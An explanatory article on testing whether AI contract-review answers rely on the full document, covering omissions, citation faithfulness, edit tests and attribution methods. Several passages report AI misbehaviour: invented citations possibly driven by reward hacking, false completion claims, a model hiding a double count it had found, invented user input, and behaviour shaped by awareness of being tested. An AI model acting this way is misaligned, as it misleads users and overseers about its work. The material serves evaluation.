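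The simplest task was to say whether a contract contained a flaw, with the original available for comparison. Roy Choudhury and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Flash first on the CUAD contracts, with an F1 score of about 64%. But its other scores imply that about half of the contracts had flaws, in which case a model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 score of about 66%. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "yes" most of the time, and its accuracy was about 48%, no better than chance.

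In the ContractNLI agreements, the flaw that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 detected least often was missing text that put the contract in conflict with the law. Their detection rates were 66%, 63% and 15%. In the CUAD contracts, missing text was about as hard to detect as the other flaws. Llama 3.3 did worst there on structural flaws that conflicted with the law, with an F1 score of 6.9%.

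The models also had to find and explain the flaws. AI judges rated the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but about 2 for completeness.

All four models in *CLAUSE* were small or already dated when the paper appeared, and much stronger ones have come out since. OpenAI quotes Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, as saying that in early tests GPT-6 Astra pointed out unsupported assumptions and gaps in legal documents. This is encouraging, but it is a customer's endorsement in a product announcement and includes no figures.

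### Why "no such clause" is harder to support

The answer "Yes, liability is capped" depends on two statements but cites a passage for only the first. Anyone can check the first, "Clause 14.2 caps liability at one year's fees," by reading that clause. Confirming the second, "The agreement contains no exception for data breaches," requires reading all 230 pages, because a single sentence anywhere could create an exception.

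In *LegalHalluLens*, "no such clause" answers were wrong 3–8% of the time, compared with 17–30% for "clause found", mostly because about two-thirds of the questions had no clause to find. A customer can catch a falsely reported clause by looking for it in the document, but a missed clause is harder to catch because the answer doesn't point to any text to check.

The miss rate also affects how much a "yes" should reassure the customer. In the earlier example, a "yes" from a model that had the schedules lowered the chance of an exception from 30% to about 2%, assuming the model missed 5% of exceptions. With GPT-5.2's miss rate of 11.6%, the chance would be about 5%. If the model missed half of all exceptions, it would be 18%. A miss rate that high is plausible for a weaker model, since Llama 3.3 missed 52.8% of the clauses that set amounts or limits.

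Models may also find it harder to notice missing text than added text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. When the researchers instead added lines from Harry Potter to poems, all three models they tested found nearly all of the added lines.

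Fu and colleagues suggest that attention works by matching text that is present, so a gap gives it nothing to match. When they put a "missing line" marker in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. This fits their explanation, although the marker also shows the model where to look. The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may do poorly on contracts that lack a single sentence.

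These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Many AI products can now write and run a short program that solves the task perfectly by comparing the two versions. But the customer has no complete copy of the agreement to compare with the file, so a model can judge what is missing only from the contract's own references and from what such contracts usually contain.

The model also has to recognize when a contract doesn't address something. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) asked models whether a contract covered a scenario, excluded it or didn't address it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 509 of 580 cases. A common mistake among the models was to treat a contract's silence as an exclusion. If a model tells a customer that an agreement doesn't cover data breaches, the customer can therefore ask it to quote the words that exclude them.

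One remedy is to replace a question about what is missing with a list of questions about what is present. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written clinical notes, recommends this because a checker has nothing to point to when something has been left out. The customer could list every schedule and annex in the table of contents and ask which sentence in each one, if any, changes clause 14.2. If the model skips Schedule 6, the customer will notice the missing entry. The answers don't prove that the model read each schedule correctly, and the method won't help with an exception in a part of the agreement that isn't on the list.

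A more thorough check also produces more false alarms. If a model wrongly flags 1% of pages, it has a 90% chance of flagging at least one of the 230 pages. Similarly, in the table above, Gemini 3 Flash missed the fewest clauses but reported the most that weren't there. For a £7 million question, a few false alarms are acceptable because the customer can check each one in a minute or two.

### Asking about the clause directly

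If the customer already knows about Schedule 6, asking "What does Schedule 6 say about clause 14.2?" can show why the first answer left it out. The question names the schedule and uses the contract's own wording, which removes most of the difficulty that NoLiMa measures. If the whole file was in the active context from the start and the model now describes the exception correctly, it had the schedule but failed to use it in its first answer. In a product that searches the file, the follow-up question may have retrieved the schedule for the first time.

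If the model still can't describe the exception, the text may not have reached it in readable form, and the customer can check the upload again. If it describes the exception but still concludes that the cap applies, it has probably misunderstood the clause.

A customer who doesn't know about the schedule can still ask a question using words that an exception would probably contain, such as "Does any provision disapply, override or limit clause 14.2 for a Data Breach? Cite the lines." Asking for citations may improve the answer as well as make it easier to check. In Banerjee and colleagues' NoLiMa tests, the Sonnet and Gemini models were 9 to 19 percentage points more accurate on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters when they had to cite lines. GPT-OSS-120B didn't improve. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole gain.

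Putting the question before the contract instead of after it may also help. In Fu and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 78.8% on poems when the instructions came first and 66.1% when they came last.

A correct answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the clause affected the original answer. To test that, the customer has to change what the clause says and ask the original question again.

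## What citations, quotations and claims of full review prove

Changing the contract and asking again takes some effort, so most people first look for support in the answer, such as a quotation, a clause number, or a statement that the model has reviewed the whole document. The table ranks these from strongest to weakest evidence that the model had the text.

| Sign in the answer | What it supports | In the supply agreement |
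|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of unusual wording | The model had that passage | Quoting the 19-hour deadline shows that it had the reporting clause |
| Correct clause number | The model had the clause, or another passage that mentions it | "14.2" could come from the clause or from a cross-reference |
| Exact quotation of standard wording | The model may have had the passage | A common exclusion of indirect loss could come from training |
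| "I have reviewed the entire document" | Very little | The model could write this with or without Schedule 6 |

Like any other matching detail, the first three signs are evidence only about the passage they come from.

### Exact quotations

A model can quote a passage by copying it from the active context or by predicting the wording from the many contracts in its training data. If it predicts each word correctly with probability p, its chance of getting n words in a row right is pⁿ.

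The supply agreement might contain the common exclusion "In no event shall either party be liable for any indirect, incidental, special or consequential damages." Suppose a model without the clause would predict each of these 16 words correctly 95% of the time. It would get the whole sentence right 44% of the time. If a model with the clause would quote it correctly 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.2. A correct quotation would therefore raise the probability that the model had the clause from 60% to 76%.

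By contrast, if a model without the clause had a 30% chance of predicting each of the 11 words in "within 19 hours, by telephone, to the Customer's office in Leeds", it would get them all right less than once in 500,000 tries. The percentages are invented, but any plausible ones would leave a huge difference between the chances of guessing the two quotations.

If a model exactly quotes the key sentence in Schedule 6, "Clause 14.2 shall not apply to a Data Breach," that is strong evidence that it had access to the sentence when it quoted it. Without the schedule, the model would have to guess that the exception exists, which clause it changes and which defined term it uses.

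An accurate quotation can also leave out words that change its meaning. "Apply to a Data Breach" appears in Schedule 6 exactly as quoted, but the word before it is "not". Reading the whole sentence in the file, and the sentences on either side, helps catch such omissions.

### Clause numbers

A correct clause number is harder to guess than standard wording, but a model has more ways to get it without the clause. Suppose a model with none of the agreement has a one-in-ten chance of guessing that the liability clause is number 14, and a one-in-three chance of guessing that the cap is in its second paragraph. It would guess "14.2" once in 30 tries, and the correct number would raise a 60% belief to about 98%. If the model had the table of contents, which lists "14. Limitation of liability", it would only have to guess the ".2", and the belief would rise to just 81%. Similarly, a model could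 refer the customer to "Schedule 6 (Data Protection)" when it had only the title.

Models also invent citations, and asking for citations can make this worse. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to be useful assistants. The further training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Across twelve models, asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the assistant versions than in the base models.

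One possible reason is that training rewards answers that look well sourced. A simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations rated the trained versions' answers higher 86% of the time, because it rewarded the number of citations without checking them.

That study is about citing sources in general. A model with the contract in its active context can copy the clause number from the text, and in Banerjee and colleagues' tests, several models became more accurate when they had to cite lines. Asking for clause numbers is therefore still useful, but if the clause is missing from the active context, the model may give an invented number. The customer can check the number by opening the clause.

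### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the sentence, and faithful if the model also relied on that document. Their example is the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin." The citation is both correct and faithful if the model takes the fact from the document it cites. If the model instead generates the answer from its training and then finds a document that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalization. Post-rationalization can also produce an incorrect citation, such as one to a document that mentions Berlin only for its nightlife.

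The model correctly cites clause 14.2, which caps liability at one year's fees. But it would have written the same sentence whether it read the figure there or started from the usual commercial term and then looked for a clause that matched.

A customer who only wants to confirm the amount of the cap can open clause 14.2 and doesn't need to know which of these happened. The difference matters more when checking what the model left out, because a model that settles on an answer first and then looks for support may stop looking once it finds clause 14.2.

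The usual ways of scoring citations don't detect this kind of omission. Citation precision is the share of citations that are correct, and citation recall is the share of the answer's statements that have a correct citation. The answer "Liability is capped at one year's fees (clause 14.2)" has one statement and one correct citation, so it scores 100% on both. Schedule 6 doesn't affect either score because the answer has no statement about it.

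### Citations that follow the words

To find out how often models post-rationalize, Wallat and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to answer from supplied documents. It answered real search questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens, into a different passage and asked again. If the model cited passages for their meaning, the added phrase should not have changed its citations.

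When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from an unrelated document, and 57% of the time if the passage was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before. The paper's summary describes the second result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited, and ordinary answers don't involve passages altered for a test.

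In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still there.

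They also added a control, which measured how often the model would have cited the passage without the added words. This was important for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. It cited those 79–90% of the time after the change, but it had cited all of them before. We may therefore learn little from Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% for such passages, if it includes citations anywhere in the answer.

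For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the added words led to a citation for the same sentence in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia. On a fourth set, based on web pages, the figure was 2.9%. Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. Two had about the same rates as the original model, and one was slightly worse. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, so training for correct answers didn't make the citations much more faithful.

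Khan and Bhuyan call about one citation in seven unfaithful, but their experiment doesn't establish that. The switch to the cartoon shows that matching words can determine which passage the model cites, but not that the model ignored the article on Ledger in its first answer. The test can also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that answers from memory and then cites the best supporting passage wouldn't switch.

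In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document containing the answer and once with an unrelated one. They copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed its preference for adding a citation. An important early step was recognizing that a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of its answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on that preference.

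This suggests the model can decide to cite through a process that runs alongside the one that forms the answer. Matching by shared words could easily happen in a contract, since a question about liability shares its main word with clause 14.2 but not with the exception in Schedule 6. When questions needed several documents, the same model cited exactly the right set in only 0.1% of 6,808 cases, though some formatting differences made that figure too low.

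All three experiments used small or older models and short factual questions, so their rates don't apply to GPT-6 or Claude Fable. Newer models can also give answers that are disconnected from their citations, as GPT-5 did when Banerjee and colleagues changed a text to contradict common knowledge.

### When the cited source holds the opposite

Sometimes a citation doesn't support the sentence it's attached to. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study by Magesh and others at Stanford, tested three AI research tools for lawyers in spring 2024 with 202 legal questions. The researchers called a correct answer "misgrounded" if it misinterpreted the source it cited or cited one that didn't apply. Two tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, gave false or misgrounded answers to more than one question in six. The third, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, did so for a third of the questions. These figures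 include false answers, so they don't measure miscitation alone, and the tools are long out of date.

Many of the individual errors resemble the mistake about the supply agreement. Westlaw's tool cited an Alaska case for a rule against certain claims for emotional damage. The lower court had applied that rule, but the Supreme Court of Alaska reversed it in the decision that the tool cited. The LexisNexis tool presented a rule as current law and cited the case that had overruled it. A reader who opened either decision would have found the rule discussed there, much as the customer finds the cap in clause 14.2, but would have had to read on to learn that it no longer applied.

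LexisNexis had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". The study concluded that this was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

The researchers also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. They suspected that the software added citations after the model wrote its text and left out any case that Westlaw's database marked as bad law. If so, the statements without a citation were the most likely to be false. In a contract review, an uncited sentence such as "No exceptions apply" deserves the same suspicion.

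### Checking quotations with a program

Software can do part of this checking automatically. Bowers, Caminada and colleagues (2026), in *ABDA-NL*, describe a tool for exploring legal and other arguments, such as a court case about who owned a valuable baseball. When a user asks a question, the software selects passages from the case documents, including at least one from each, and tells the model to quote its sources word for word. It then checks the draft before showing it:

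1. It compares each citation with the collection of documents.
2. It compares each quotation with the exact passages it gave the model.
3. If something doesn't match, it returns the draft to the model once with an explanation.
4. If the second draft also fails, the user sees a short notice instead of an answer.

The user can open each verified quotation where it appears in the source. Bowers and colleagues also allow a model into the tool only if every quotation it gives in repeated trials matches the documents.

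The second step, comparing the quotation with the passages the software supplied to the model, is better than searching the original file. A model could predict a standard clause word for word, so the quotation could match the file even if the software had never supplied that clause. A match in the supplied passages shows that the model received it.

The wrong answer about the supply agreement would still pass the check, because clause 14.2 was among the passages, the quotation matches, and the program doesn't look for Schedule 6. Quoting "apply to a Data Breach" without the "not" would also pass, since those words appear in the passage. Showing the full sentence around each quotation would let the reader notice the omission. Exact matching can also reject a correct quotation if conversion has altered the text, so a failed check is a reason to look at the page.

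### "I have reviewed the entire document"

A model writes a claim of full review as it writes any other sentence, by predicting text that fits, without looking the answer up in a log. If the software cut the file at token 110,000, the model has only the text before the cut and may have no sign that more followed. It can sometimes work this out, for instance when the table of contents lists a Schedule 6 that never appears.

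Suppose the customer asks, "Did you review the whole agreement?" To use invented figures, a model with all of it might answer yes 95% of the time, and a model with only part of it 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a "yes" is about 1.2, which raises a 60% belief that the model had everything to only 64%. A "no" is much more informative, because its ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25, which lowers the same belief to 27%. The customer can therefore mostly ignore a claim of full review, but an admission that part of the file is missing is worth following up.

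An agent can better describe what it read, because the results of its searches and page requests stay in its active context unless the software has condensed them. If it asked for pages 138–204 and received only the first 23 pages, it could report that accurately or claim to have reviewed the whole range, and either report could be checked against the log.

Even a model that has the whole agreement can't easily observe what influenced its answer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes an early version of the model checking expense claims. The model found that one receipt fell under several overlapping rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap, but the final output gave the double-counted total without the note. A user who saw only that output would have seen no sign that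 the model had found the problem.

### How Anthropic measures misleading answers

Anthropic does test for some of these failures. The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, has two relevant measures besides input hallucination:

- *Important omissions* are failures to mention facts that the user would clearly find important.
- *False completion claims* are statements that a task is complete, successful or verified when it isn't.

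Inventing or seriously misstating a clause of the supply agreement would be an input hallucination, and leaving out Schedule 6 would be an important omission. The statement "I have reviewed the entire document" would be a false completion claim if the model had opened only part of the agreement.

The scores come from an automated audit. Anthropic wrote about 2,100 scenario descriptions, mostly by hand, and ran about 4,100 sessions in which one Claude model played the user, set up tools and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Another Claude model judged the transcripts on several dozen measures, each out of 10. It applied nearly every measure to every transcript, including many where the behaviour was unlikely to come up. Anthropic therefore considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

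Mythos 5.1 invented inputs less often and made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models. Important omissions were among the measures that stayed broadly the same. This is the least encouraging result for the customer, whose problem is an omission.

There are a few clear cases of models inventing input in real use. Someone at Anthropic asked Fable 5.1 to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. The model claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anthropic's monitoring found erratic behaviour of this general kind in less than 0.001% of the model's outputs.

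A separate measure tracks how often, in training, a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks that all the compared models shared, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18%, or about one in 550, for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the measure to flag only clear-cut cases, so the real rates are probably higher. If the software removed part of a file before the model started, the model could also report in good faith that it had reviewed the whole file. The measure wouldn't catch that error, because the report wouldn't contradict anything the model had done.

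The audit has limits that matter for long contracts. Anthropic lists unrealistic scenarios and weak coverage of very long sessions among its possible blind spots. Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 35% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The September scores also no longer describe the newest models, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

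The "Lazy investigation" test in the Opus 5 card puts the model in charge of a failing computing job. The evidence is confusing, and a careless model would take a healthy machine out of service. Opus 5 was the first Claude model to reach the right conclusion on every problem. Despite its name, the test doesn't measure whether a model reads everything.

But in all of those problems, the right decision was to leave the machine alone. A model that never acted would get a perfect score without investigating anything. Anthropic acknowledges this and explains that Claude Opus 4.7 beat the newer Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant, not more thorough. A contract test in which every agreement had an exception would have the same flaw, since a model could pass by always warning of one.

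Another test in the same card is closer to the customer's problem. Anthropic asked models to analyze data with existing code, and either the data or the code contained an obvious flaw that the request didn't mention. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 all found and reported the flaw every time. To flag the clause in Schedule 6, a model would also have to report something nobody asked about, but that clause is one sentence in 150,000 tokens, while these projects were small.

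### Asking for something checkable

The customer can ask the model to quote the last sentence of the file instead of asking whether it reviewed the whole agreement. If the software kept only the beginning, the request for a quotation may be enough to reveal that the rest is missing.

Text can also be missing from the middle, so a more thorough check is to ask for quotations from several places. If the model has 73% of the agreement and the customer picks n places at random, the chance that the model has all of them is 0.73ⁿ, which is 21% for five places and 4% for ten. Small gaps are much harder to find. If only one of the 230 pages is missing, ten questions on ten different pages have about a 4% chance of covering the missing page.

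If a product searches the file for each question, a correct quotation is weaker evidence that the model reviewed the clause for its earlier answer, because the product may have retrieved the clause only when the user asked about it.

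## Testing the system by changing the document

A saved record can show that Schedule 6 reached the model, but not that the schedule affected the answer. To test whether it did, the customer can change a clause in the agreement and ask the original question again. If the new answer reflects the change, the changed clause was in the active context and the model used it, at least in that run.

### Testing one clause

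The test uses three versions of the file and the same question each time: "Is the supplier's liability for the breach capped?"

1. *Original.* Ask about the unchanged agreement five times.
2. *Removal test.* Replace the key sentence of Schedule 6 with harmless text of about the same length, and ask five times.
3. *Edit test.* Change what the sentence does, and ask five times.

Changing "Clause 14.2 shall not apply to a Data Breach" to "Clause 14.2 shall apply to a Data Breach at twice the stated amount" makes the right answer £4 million. The right answer for the original file is no cap, and a model that has only clause 14.2 would answer £2 million, so the three answers are all different. The new sentence doesn't look strange, because real contracts often set a higher cap for data breaches. Just deleting the "not" would be useless here, because the right answer would become "Yes, at one year's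 fees", which is also what a model without the schedule would answer.

Each run needs a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off, so that an earlier answer can't influence a later one. In a project, the customer should delete the original file before uploading the altered one, or the search may return both. The question shouldn't mention that anything is missing, because Asadi and colleagues found that models guess less well when told to guess. The customer should also keep the altered copies where nobody could mistake one for the real contract.

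Repeating the question separates the effect of the edit from ordinary variation between runs. Suppose all five runs on the original document give one answer and all five on the edited document give another. If the edit had no effect, the chance of those ten answers dividing this way would be 1 in 252. With three runs of each, it would be 1 in 20. At the 13 cents Hany and colleagues paid for a whole-file answer, all fifteen runs would cost about $2.

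### Reading the results

| Original | Sentence removed | Cap doubled | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | £2 million | £4 million | The model reviewed the clause |
| £2 million | £2 million | £2 million | The clause didn't reach the model, or the model didn't use it |
| No cap | No cap | £4 million | The model used the clause, but could also guess the exception or find it elsewhere |
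| No cap | No cap | No cap | The answer came from another passage or from training |
| No cap | £2 million | No cap | The model noticed an exception but didn't follow its wording |
| £2 million | £2 million | £4 million | The model misread the original, or the edit made the clause easier to find |

The customer's model answered £2 million, so the second and last rows apply. The test can't distinguish a clause that never reached the model from one the model ignored. To find out which happened, the customer has to look for the sentence in the final request, or paste it next to clause 14.2 and ask again.

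The third row shows why a removal test isn't enough, since only the edit reveals that the model was following the text.

If a clause has no bearing on the question, such as the packaging terms in Schedule 3, the tester has to add a sentence to it that would affect the answer. The tester also has to check the record of the original run to confirm that the schedule was present, without the added sentence.

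### Earlier answers and odd edits

A customer who got the wrong answer on Tuesday and runs the test on Friday is testing Friday's system. The provider may have changed the model or the search in between, and even an unchanged system can answer differently by chance.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports tests of how models handle reference material that covers only part of a question. The temperature was set to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next word every time. On one question, nine of ten runs agreed at first, but six days later all three repeat runs gave the opposite answer. The customer should therefore alternate the three versions on the same day, rather than compare new runs of the edited versions with an old run of the original. The customer would still need a record saved on Tuesday to establish what the model received that day.

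The edit can also distort the result. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran an edit test on hundreds of questions with passages from Wikipedia. They changed a value, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages, and asked six small open models again. A model that had used the passages should have given the new value. Of the answers that gave either the old or the new value, 1.2% to 15.7% gave the old one, depending on the model.

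That rate rose as the researchers moved the date further. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of answers kept the old date after a change of 2 to 5 years, 8.2% after 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% after 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of the records for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the answer included both the new value and the one learned in training, with an objection that the source seemed wrong.

A model has no memory of the fees in a private contract, so it should be more likely to use a changed fee than a changed historical date. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-7B kept the old value for 13.2% of the claims it could have made without the passages, and for 2.9% of the claims it couldn't. But models have learned what contracts usually contain, and would probably object to a cap of £2 billion or correct it.

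An odd edit could also draw attention that ordinary text wouldn't. If the new sentence shares more words with the question than the old one did, the search might bring up a chunk it would otherwise miss. Abbas and colleagues didn't test for this. The tester can reduce the risk by writing the edit in the contract's style and checking that the chunk ranks about as high in the search as it did before.

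Traces of the original value left in the document cause a different error. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the values in the passages but not in their titles, so a passage about 2029 could still be titled "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that read 2016 from the title looked as if it had answered from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates of answering from memory. In a contract, the old term may remain in a summary at the front, a heading or a worked example.

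### Removing every passage in turn

The customer can edit Schedule 6 only if they know it matters. Attribution methods try to find the influential passages automatically, by removing parts of the text and measuring how the answer's probability changes. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one passage at a time. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the formula:

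score of a passage = log P(answer, with the whole text) − log P(answer, without that passage)

A high score means the answer becomes much less likely when the passage is removed. The method takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate run for every passage. The supply agreement has perhaps 4,500 sentences, so testing each one would mean processing about 675 million tokens.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, proposed a cheaper way. Their method works in three steps:

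1. It removes a random half or so of the sentences and calculates how likely the model would be to give the same answer. It repeats this 32 to 256 times with different selections.
2. It fits a simple formula that predicts those probabilities (on a logarithmic scale) by adding up one score for each sentence that remains.
3. It favours formulas in which most scores are zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

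In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. For the supply agreement, 32 runs would process about 2.4 million tokens and 256 runs about 19 million. A text of 4,500 sentences may need more runs than that, although scoring whole clauses instead of sentences would reduce the number needed.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the method worked well on two small models. When they planted a malicious instruction in the text, it ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. An exception that the model ignored is harder to detect, because the method explains the answer the model gave. For "Yes, at one year's fees", it would point to clause 14.2, which the customer has already read.

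The score for Schedule 6 could still be informative. If the schedule had made "no" more likely, removing it would make "yes" more likely, and its score would be negative. A score near zero would mean it had little influence. Software that shows only the highest scores would hide this difference. The extension proposed in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* would also hide it, because it turns negative scores into zeros before deciding whether an answer came from the text or from training.

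Removal also fails when two passages contain the same information. Suppose the exception appears in both Schedule 6 and a summary at the front, and the model correctly answers that there is no cap. Removing either passage leaves the other, so the answer doesn't change and leave-one-out gives both a score of about zero. ContextCite removes both in about a quarter of its runs, so it detects that they matter, but it gives each about half the credit that a single passage would get.

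In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a necessary fact also appears outside the location listed in a benchmark of long documents. This was true for 19.5% of the questions they checked, and for about half of those about financial reports. They then covered up the facts in the documents and asked four models the questions again. Of the questions each model had originally answered correctly, 41–56% were still answered correctly when only the listed location was covered, but incorrectly when every copy was covered. Removing the fact from one location would have suggested that those answers didn't depend on it. The 41–56% range comes from only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the effect was large for all four, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol.

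The remedy is to remove or edit every copy together. In the supply agreement, a search for "14.2" and "Data Breach" should find most of them. As Yuan and colleagues point out, changing all the copies shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read. To find that out, a tester could put a different figure in each copy, but the model might then comment on the contradiction instead of answering.

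Newer methods don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Learning to Attribute with Attention (2025)* also judges attributions by how far the answer's probability falls when the highest-scoring sources are removed, so a second copy of a source can make a correct attribution look wrong. Abbas and colleagues found that ContextCite did no better than chance at distinguishing answers that followed their edits from answers that kept the old value.

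These methods also need the model's exact probabilities, which are generally unavailable for the most capable commercial models. For one important clause, the fifteen-run test is simpler and easier to interpret.

### Testing many contracts

A company that plans to use a product for hundreds of contracts needs to know how often it misses exceptions, and under what conditions. One way to find out is to plant an exception in each of many contracts, edit it, and count how often the answer follows. The contracts should differ in the features that are most likely to matter:

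| Feature | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the exception | First quarter of the file | Last quarter |
| Distance from the rule | Next clause | 100 pages away |
| Wording | "Liability for a Data Breach is not capped" | "Clause 14.2 shall not apply to a Data Breach" |
| File length | 40,000 tokens | 150,000 tokens |

If the rule always stays near the front of the contract, an exception at the back is also far from the rule. To separate the effects of position and distance, the tester has to move the rule as well in some contracts. The contracts' lengths should fall on both sides of any known limit, such as the 110,000 tokens that ChatGPT Enterprise was documented to include directly.

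The evaluation also needs three kinds of control:

- *The same file twice.* This shows how often answers change by themselves. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol identical inputs twice, 3% of its answers to their control questions changed between right and wrong.
- *An irrelevant edit.* Changing a sentence about packaging shows whether any alteration upsets the answer. Covering random lines made 4–10% of correct answers wrong in the same study.
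- *Contracts without an exception.* These catch a model that always warns of one.

Someone has to read every altered contract to check the change. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes attempts to remove single facts completely from clinical notes, of which only 71 of 126 passed a check. Most of the failed attempts left the fact in the note in some form or made the note read unnaturally. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the notes, and contracts also repeat information.

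### An example with 100 contracts

Suppose a company tests 100 contracts this way. The answer changes to match the edit in 82 of them. When the company asks the same question twice about each unedited contract, the answer changes in 6.

Those 6 limit how much of the result could be luck. A random change would also have to match the edited term, which is unlikely if the edit introduces a distinctive figure. Even if all 6 would have matched by accident, that leaves 76 answers that followed the edit for a reason other than chance. Sampling error matters more, because 82 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of 73% to 88%.

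The company then uses the saved records to find out where the other 18 failed. It looks for the exception first in the converted text and then in the final request.

| Stage | Contracts at the start | Failed here | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 100 | 3 | 97% |
| Search | 97 | 11 | 89% |
| Use by the model | 86 | 4 | 95% |

Fourteen of the 18 failures happened before the model received the clause. Even a model that used every clause it received would raise the total only from 82 to 86. With a perfect search, the model would receive all 97 converted clauses, and if it still used 95% of them, the total would be about 92. The company should therefore improve the search before paying for a better model. It should also read the four answers in the last row. An answer that changed to a wrong figure suggests the model misread the clause, while an answer that didn't change suggests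 the model didn't use it.

The varied features can show what makes the search fail. Suppose the answer followed the edit in 47 of the 50 contracts where the exception shared words with the question, and in 35 of the 50 where it didn't. The difference is 24 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14, so wording probably matters. But the four features produce 16 combinations with only about six contracts in each, too few to support conclusions about any single combination.

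### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability p, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

highest failure rate compatible with no failures ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is a 95% upper bound, so 60 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 5%. A company that reviews 1,000 contracts a year could still miss up to 50 exceptions. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 clean trials. The rule is only approximate for small numbers of trials, but six clean trials are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%.

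The trials must also be independent. Asking about one contract 60 times shows only how the system handles that contract. Using 60 contracts from the same template is only slightly better, since one awkward heading could make the search fail in all of them. Mohammadi had 450 scored answers in each test, but they came from only 30 cases, so the margins of error are based on the 30 cases.

### How an omission gets full marks

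Many evaluations score answers automatically without editing the document. They often compare the answers with the text that the search returned, and this can hide the error that the customer cares about.

A common measure is faithfulness, as calculated by the RAGAS software. According to the summary in *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026), a model splits the answer into statements and checks each one against the retrieved text:

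faithfulness = supported statements ÷ all statements

Suppose the search returned clause 14.2 but not Schedule 6. The wrong answer states that clause 14.2 caps liability at one year's fees and that the cap covers this breach. Read alone, clause 14.2 supports both statements because it limits the supplier's "total liability". The table compares this answer with the right one, which states that clause 14.2 sets a cap and that Schedule 6 removes it for data breaches.

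| Answer | Supported by the retrieved chunks | Supported by the whole file | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, at one year's fees (clause 14.2)" | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| "No. Schedule 6 removes the cap in clause 14.2 for data breaches" | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The wrong answer scores 100% when checked against the chunks, while the right one scores 50%. The right answer scores higher when both are checked against the whole file. The chunk score is still useful alongside the other two. A high chunk score with a low whole-file score suggests that the search missed something, while the opposite suggests that the model guessed or had another source.

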